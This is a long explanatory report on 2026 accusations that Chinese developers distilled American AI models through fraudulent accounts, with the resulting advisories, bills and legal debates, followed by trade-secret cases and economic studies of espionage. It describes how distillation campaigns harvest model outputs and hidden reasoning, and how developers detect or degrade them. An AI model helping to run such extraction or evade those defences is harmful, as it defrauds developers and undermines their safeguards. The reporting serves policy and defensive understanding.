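A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the prompt is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Training then tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

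Loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote, given everything before it. If the student gives that token a 5% chance, the token adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the chance to 50%, the token adds about 0.7. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this loss. Developers also use it to train models on ordinary web pages. The main difference in distillation is that another model wrote the text.

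A customer usually sees only the tokens the teacher chose, but the student would learn more from the teacher's full list of probabilities. If the teacher gave "cat" 60%, "kitten" 30% and "truck" almost nothing, the text shows only "cat", while the full list also shows that "kitten" was a good alternative and "truck" was not. In the original 2015 version of the technique, the student learned to match the whole list, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Developers can still do this with their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it as the teacher in the same way.

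Hidden reasoning is valuable for a similar reason. Many models work through a problem before they answer, and their developers often hide this working or show customers only a summary. A final answer gives the student the teacher's conclusion but not the steps that led to it. In experiments with mathematics problems, Allouah and colleagues found that students gained some ability even from the summaries that commercial frontier models provide.

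*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much the teacher's reasoning helps a student that carries out tasks on websites. Removing the teacher's reasoning cut the student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Keeping only the first 250 characters of each passage of reasoning lowered it more, to 26.8%.

### The companies' accusations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others were distilling their models. OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

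Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors |
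| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the reasoning and tool use that agents need |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, but a count of exchanges can understate their value. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good answers, which improves the model without copying Claude's wording.

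Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same activity. It did not publish the records, and it competes with the companies it accused. According to Caixin Global, Anthropic told the Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The April memo and the September advisory

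In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies. He promised to share information with developers, help them work out better defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. He argued that anyone who built a model on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

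In July Kratsios said Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's advanced Fable model. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

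The agencies also listed the models each company had used. They said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. They also disputed DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data from distillation, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports.

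The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that officials ordered the campaigns or received the results. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, supports this caution. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that the government encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models.

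The agencies can draw on secret intelligence and have no AI model to sell, so their advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible. But outsiders can't check it any more easily than they can check MI5's alert. The two accounts also may not be fully independent, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation.

### Few penalties so far

In spring 2026 the White House decided not to blacklist DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid raising tensions ahead of a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put none of the accused companies on the Entity List over distillation. Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025, when it was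 called Zhipu AI, but for helping to modernise China's military.

On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill aimed directly at distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give officials 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could freeze their assets but would not have to.

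Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a milder bipartisan bill from October would have the government write guidance on countering distillation.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may hurt the accused companies more. It requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It applies whether or not a company has distilled a rival's model.

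### How much can 16 million answers teach?

If each exchange Anthropic counted contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be:

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

A developer might train a large model on 15 trillion tokens, so these exchanges would make up about 0.1% of one training run, split among three companies. DeepSeek's share would be about 0.001%. The real figures could be much higher, because exchanges in which an agent writes code can be long. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 1%.

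These percentages make the campaigns look less important than they may have been. Most of the 15 trillion tokens are ordinary text, from which a model learns language and facts. Developers then use far smaller sets of worked examples to teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. An amount of text that is trivial next to the 15 trillion tokens can be a large share of these examples. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

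The answers are also cheap to buy. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 16 billion tokens would cost $240,000. Adding that to DeepSeek's $5.6 million would raise the figure by only about 4%. The stronger form of the agencies' complaint is that an American developer had already paid for the research that made the answers good.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) considers a frontier model's answers an efficient way to start teaching a student model to reason, but says people have "oversold" the effect on Chinese progress. It doubts that losing access to those answers would hold Chinese developers back much. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model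 design.

The experiments with mathematics problems and websites covered only narrow tasks, so they can't show how much training on American models' answers improves a model such as Kimi K3. A better test would be to train the model twice, once with those answers and once without, but only Moonshot could do that. As Just Security points out, the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

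Anthropic's new defences provide a rough substitute for that test. In October the company said they had cut by 90–99% the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract. The following month Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas computing then threatened to delay it until 2027.

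If that person is right, distillation saved Z.AI at least some weeks. But on 23 November the company still released GLM-5.4, which it built on an older model and says matches models about three times the size. This fits the prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. One delayed model and one anonymous source are weak evidence for either side.

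### Replies from China

China's Commerce Ministry responded after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, the ministry says the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing", and amount to a double standard because, it says, many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models have come out too soon after American ones to depend on distilling them, and that some already lead the world.

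The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train on a teacher model's answers late in a model's development, after the longest stage of training. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The charge of a double standard is better supported. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Moonshot allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. An American start-up therefore generally can't train a competing model on Claude's outputs, but it can train one on the outputs of a Chinese model that may itself have been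 trained on them.

A defence bill in the Senate would bar the Pentagon from using models from a list of Chinese companies that includes Moonshot, along with any model "substantially derived" from those models, including by distillation. Depending on how officials interpret "substantially", the ban might cover an American model like Inkling.

Chinese officials were less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. None of the six companies named in the September advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment, so the public has heard mainly from their accusers.

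### Ordinary practice, or protection for incumbents?

Nobody in the dispute says distillation is always wrong. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and, like its competitors, uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models. The three US agencies also accept that it is legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks most of what people now call distillation would be better called training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote.

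Critics suspect that some of the alarm is commercially motivated. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models. Those models are cheap or free and compete with the access that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut them off from Chinese open models, according to China's Commerce Ministry.

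Large American companies also disagree with one another. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorised data collection. They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction rather than sweeping restrictions. On 10 August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and stressed that it had used distillation throughout training.

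The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run open models, just as Anthropic sells access to a closed one. The signatories did not defend fraudulent accounts in their letter, so the two sides are closer on the facts than the publicity suggests. They disagree mainly about how broad the remedy should be.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions, but it partly supports the critics' reading. It counts lost revenue among the harms, because American developers hope to recover billions in training costs by selling access to their models. It also addresses the charge that American companies are hypocritical because they trained their own models on text scraped from the internet. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that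 copyright owners can sue those companies in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping American capabilities out of China's military.

An accusation can be true even if the accuser has a commercial motive, but the motive is a reason to look at what the accuser asks for. Blocking fraudulent accounts protects Anthropic from fraud and leaves its competitors' models on the market, while a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect it from competition, including from models developed without Claude's outputs. The security argument is also much weaker for contract terms that stop an honest American customer from training a competing model.

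### Espionage, breach of contract or neither

A customer who signs up honestly and trains a competing model on the answers has broken only the terms of use. Doing the same through thousands of accounts opened under false details is also deceptive and may be a crime. It is harder to show that either practice steals a trade secret. The Economic Espionage Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret but excludes reverse engineering, and training a model on answers obtained through fake accounts has features of both.

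It is also unclear what would count as the trade secret. A developer can hardly call its model's answers secret when it sells them to anyone with an account. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate because the developer withholds it. Just Security calls the trade secret question novel and suggests that the law against unauthorised access to computers may fit better, though prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

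Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would have to show that the taker intended or knew that a theft would benefit China's government. Their espionage case against Ding failed on that requirement. The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" describes what officials in Beijing knew, not what the taker intended or knew.

That requirement would be easier to meet if the distillers worked for the state. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters story, reports from a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train systems meant to advance China's defence. This is some of the clearest public evidence of an American model contributing to foreign military research, but using the outputs this way would not be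 espionage under the Act unless they were trade secrets.

Most of the conduct in the 2026 accusations therefore looks like breach of contract combined with fraud. Congress could create a new offence or penalty, but would need to define it carefully. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics of the Model Theft Act say it relies too much on breaches of terms of service, private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. These critics would limit the Act to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

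Limits on who may do AI research would hardly affect distillation, because a distiller gets the model's answers as a customer. It is too late to keep the technique secret, since it has been public for more than a decade. Restricting which countries may use a model is not enough by itself either, since Anthropic did not sell Claude in China when the campaigns it described took place.

The defences that work apply to the product, and they create their own problems for researchers. Developers hide reasoning that outsiders could otherwise study. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new detection system below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. The September advisory also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers.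 The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

These defences may also matter less over time. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to make more use of open-weight models as teachers, because the best of them are now strong and may be easier to learn from. A developer that downloads such a model can see its full output probabilities and any reasoning it writes, and no company can cut off access by closing an account.

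## Spying and poaching between AI companies

A company needs only a customer account to distill a rival's model. But it usually has to get source code or training methods from the rival's employees, whom it can lawfully approach with job offers. Companies in California and Taiwan have gone to court over such hires, but no one has proved in those cases that a government was involved.

### What an employee may take to a new job

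When an engineer changes jobs, the new employer is entitled to the engineer's general skill, but not to the old employer's files or secrets. For an engineer who has trained large models, general skill includes knowing how to spot a training run that is about to fail. The exact settings for the old employer's next model are probably a trade secret, even if the engineer has memorised them.

Many cases are less clear. An engineer who changes employers may know that seven of ten promising methods failed, and cannot unlearn it. The new employer saves money if the engineer steers colleagues away from those seven. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the advice came from the previous employer's secret experiments or from good judgement.

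Courts in some American states apply a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge infer that someone who takes a very similar job at a rival will end up using the old employer's secrets. California rejects the doctrine, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which bars an employee from leaving to work for a rival.

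California has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since the nineteenth century. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because people took ideas with them when they moved between companies. The economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer later found that computer workers changed jobs unusually often in Silicon Valley and other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that state law matters as well as local culture. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming studied Michigan, which began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Inventors there then changed employers less often, and the drop was sharpest among narrow specialists, a group that would include many AI researchers.

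These studies measure job changes, not innovation. Companies might also spend less on research if a rival can soon hire the people who did it.

Frequent job moves between AI companies could increase or reduce theft. They give more people a reason to copy files on their way out, but a company that can lawfully hire an engineer has less need to steal. Training methods improve so quickly that some of what an engineer knows would go out of date during a one-year non-compete. But the non-compete would also keep a skilled person out of the field for that year, and it would not stop anyone from copying files before resigning.

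### Waymo and Uber

The best-known early dispute was over self-driving cars. In February 2017 Waymo, which had begun as Google's self-driving project, sued Uber, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo had become suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. The board looked like Waymo's design for lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light.

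The judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar work, and Uber fired him. But the judge thought Waymo had overreached by claiming some general engineering approaches as trade secrets.

The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company, and the case settled before a jury could decide the question. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, which tracked the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

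### xAI's case against its former engineer

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li contains allegations, not findings. Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped to train its Grok model. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

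xAI found the upload on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that watches for data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, whereas Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first upload. According to xAI, Li then admitted in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, that he had taken files and had tried to hide it by renaming them and deleting logs. He agreed to let investigators search his accounts but said he could not remember the password to the most important one. xAI says he had changed it a week earlier.

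The company also claimed that the secrets could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". It showed no calculation, and a company suing over a theft has a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

On 2 September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days and list everywhere he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files.

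The order was close to a non-compete while it lasted, but it rested on evidence about one person's conduct. It was preliminary and was not a verdict that Li had stolen anything. His lawyer accepted that the judge would issue it but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

### xAI's case against OpenAI

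Three weeks later xAI sued OpenAI as well. It said eight employees had left for OpenAI around the same time, and alleged that some of them had taken source code or other confidential material. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), replied that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secrets, and that xAI's case depended on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), Judge Lin provisionally reasoned that xAI could hold OpenAI responsible in two ways. It could show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, or had encouraged the employees to take them. Or it could show that the employees had used the secrets in their new jobs, at least partly for OpenAI's benefit.

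To support its claim that OpenAI had encouraged Li to take code, xAI said an OpenAI recruiter had exchanged messages with him on Signal, an encrypted app, around the time of his downloads. The recruiter had replied "nw!" to a message whose contents xAI did not know. The judge thought this was too little to suggest that OpenAI wanted stolen code.

Li could not have used anything at OpenAI because he had never worked there. Another engineer had allegedly copied source code to his own device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started in a similar role there, but Judge Lin saw no allegation that he had used the code after he arrived. If copying alone were enough, she wrote, an employer could be sued whenever a new hire had secretly taken files from a previous employer.

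The judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She then refused to give xAI six months to gather more facts because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the revised suit and did not let xAI amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports her finding that asking recruits about their past work was a routine part of hiring and did not encourage theft.

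In July, OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, days after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

The dismissal leaves open whether xAI's code reached OpenAI. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to support a claim. xAI's allegations were never enough, partly because of its success against Li. OpenAI withdrew his job offer, and as Beck Reed Riden points out, keeping him out of OpenAI also removed any basis for saying that OpenAI had used what he took.

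### Proving that a rival used a secret

Even if xAI's case had got further, the company would have had to show that a particular file had influenced OpenAI's work. This is fairly easy to show with a customer list, because the rival starts calling the customers. Copied software may also leave the same odd bugs in both products.

A court can act on circumstantial evidence that a company used a rival's source code, as a dispute between two self-driving companies shows. WeRide accused its former chief executive of using WeRide's source code to start a rival, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. In 2019 a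 federal judge in California found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to a frontier developer. OpenAI already had thousands of chips and years of its own research, and it regularly releases better models anyway. A stolen training method that cut its computing costs by 10% might leave no visible sign.

If a judge in San Francisco cannot tell from outside the company whether OpenAI used a rival's code, an American official will find it at least as hard to tell whether a laboratory in Beijing did.

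### TSMC and its supplier

A Taiwanese case got much further, partly because investigators found the secrets in the cloud storage of an engineer's new employer. The engineer, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC, which makes advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple, for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC chip-making equipment. The secrets concerned the machines that etch circuits in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help his new employer sell more equipment for TSMC's most advanced production lines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

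香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that Chen Li-ming asked former colleagues to open internal documents on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. A fourth engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he logged in with the passwords of colleagues who did not know what he was doing, then sent photographs to Chen Li-ming. This went on for about a year. TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025.

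In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, and two other engineers to three years and two years. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, and the other two had not appealed, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for poor supervision, but would suspend the fine if the company paid the same sum to TSMC and the treasury. Tokyo Electron says neither the court nor its own inquiry found that the organisation was involved (Newsday, 2026).

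Chen Li-ming received ten years under Taiwan's National Security Act, which protects a list of "national core key technologies", although the judge said he mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. His conviction did not depend on an intent to benefit a foreign government, which prosecutors failed to prove in Ding's case. But the law can also apply national security rules to a salesman who steals for a company from a friendly country.

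### From a rival to a foreign service

When a secret moves from xAI to OpenAI, or from Waymo to Uber, the capability spreads inside one country. The victim loses money, but the country may lose little, or may even gain if the second company makes better use of the idea. Counting such cases as evidence of a foreign threat would exaggerate it.

They do show weaknesses at AI and chip companies that a foreign service can also exploit. Ten days before the Supreme Court's ruling, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to China's military. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that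 four former employees were charged. These allegations are untested, but if they are true, people with ordinary jobs at the same company took documents, this time for China.

A theft between companies can also help a foreign service indirectly, because it creates a second copy. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of breaking into any one company. If two companies hold the files and the risks are independent, the state's chance of getting them is:

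1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19%

The second company may also guard the files badly, because it can hardly tell its security staff what they are protecting. It might sell the files abroad, or the employee who brought them might leave for a foreign competitor.

### Remedies that fit

Access logs are the most useful remedy because they work whoever the thief works for. xAI's logs recorded the alleged upload, but the company found it ten days after Li's last day. If it had checked his recent activity when he resigned, it could have found the upload within three days, while he still worked there. Logs of file transfers would not have caught someone photographing a screen, so a company also needs to record who opens which documents and stop staff from using each other's passwords.

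**Contracts** give a company terms it can enforce. xAI based its request for a restraining order on a confidentiality agreement Li had signed on his first day. Such agreements will not stop someone who is determined to lie, and spies have even less reason to honour them.

**Injunctions** work quickly against people and companies within a court's reach. Li lived in California and OpenAI had an American business to protect, but an order from San Francisco would have little effect on someone who had already taken the files abroad. Courts are still learning how to apply injunctions to AI. In July 2026, a magistrate judge found that a former employee and his new company had broken a restraining order by continuing to run AI agents that they had built with his old employer's information or that still had access to it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to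 Sanctions* (2026).

Nationality rules are a poor defense against this threat. xAI noted in its complaint that Li is a Chinese citizen, but it did not accuse him of working for China, and the job he had accepted was at an American company. A ban on Chinese staff would have kept him out, but xAI would also have lost the work that made it want to keep him. The ban would not have stopped Chen Li-ming, who relied on old friendships at TSMC. If citizenship has no bearing on who takes files to a rival, a company that excludes a fifth of its engineers by citizenship can expect to prevent only about a fifth of these thefts.

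## How much stolen technology helps the taker

A government deciding whether to restrict AI research has to ask how much stolen technology would help a rival, because a theft that saves the rival two years justifies much stronger restrictions than one that saves two weeks. A conviction for stealing secrets doesn't settle this, since courts can convict without asking whether the secrets helped anyone. Nobody has measured the benefit of stealing AI technology, but economists have measured the benefit of East Germany's earlier campaign of state espionage.

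### What East Germany gained

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept an electronic log of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. The log lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, with their arrival dates, sources and keywords. The spying was largely a way around Western restrictions on technology exports to the communist bloc, and state enterprises could send the Stasi lists of what they wanted.

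Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched about 150,000 of these items to 16 industrial sectors. They compared the flow of stolen information into each sector with its total factor productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and equipment. If spying worked, East German sectors that received more information for their size should have gained ground on the same sectors in West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, an earlier version of the study, estimated this relationship:

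Change in the gap over three years = −0.049 × (stolen items per €1 million of output in the previous three years) + other factors

The gap is the difference between the logarithms of West and East German productivity. The other factors include patent applications in both countries and the size of the gap at the start. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per €1 million, narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

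To check whether the Stasi had sent more spies into sectors where East Germany was about to catch up anyway, the economists repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active in 1970. The estimated effect grew slightly. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had not received the stolen information, and found no similar effect.

They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a productivity gain of about 15% from spying, worth roughly €10 billion a year. The working paper's figures imply that East German productivity was about 35% of West Germany's in 1989, and applying the published estimate suggests it would have been about 30% without espionage. The spying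 brought in many times what it cost, but East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany.

A small share of the items produced most of the benefit. Fewer than 3% of the items that Stasi evaluators assessed received the rating "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. Spying helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the sectors furthest behind, the economists could not detect a reliable effect, presumably because engineers there were less able to apply what they received.

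Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. When a sector received one standard deviation more stolen information, its patent applications over the next three years fell by about half the East German average. Meyersson, quoted by the technology and security site OODA Loop, summed up espionage by saying, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." The result fits that view, though patents are only a rough measure of research.

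Stolen technology helped East Germany's electronics industry but did not let it catch up with West Germany's. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state enterprise, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered chip technology in 1988, but according to the historian Kristie Macrakis, industrial espionage had by then reached its limits in advanced computing. West German productivity in electronics was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimated that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying.

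The East German experience may not fully apply to Chinese AI companies. They compete with one another, so a company that stopped doing its own research could quickly lose customers, a risk that East German state enterprises faced little of.

### The victim's loss and the thief's gain

East and West German companies sold mostly in separate markets, so the spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) studies companies that do compete. It covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American companies, about 80% of them linked to China.

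Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40% compared with other companies in its industry. Companies that thieves had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline. Over ten years, American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60%, but Chinese exports had no net gain. A victim's large losses therefore do not prove that the thief benefited much.

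The study's finding about China is the weaker of the two. Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the thefts had failed, so something besides stolen technology was affecting the figures. Exports also do not measure military benefits, and the economists could study only publicly known thefts.

The victims' losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that in faster-moving industries the stolen technology would soon have become obsolete anyway. If so, a single theft of AI methods might do less lasting damage than the average theft in their data.

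### Why weapons are hard to copy

Some scholars doubt that stolen designs help much with advanced weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Any component may fail to work with the others, so a country needs its own laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers before it can use a stolen design. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity.

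An American spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, and even experienced engineers may be unable to explain why one design will be easier to manufacture than another. Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

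One objection is that China is much better placed to benefit from stolen technology than the Soviet Union was. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) cites China's central role in world supply chains and the many Chinese students and universities involved in global research. The objection is even stronger for AI than for jet engines, because Chinese companies already train models that compete with American ones.

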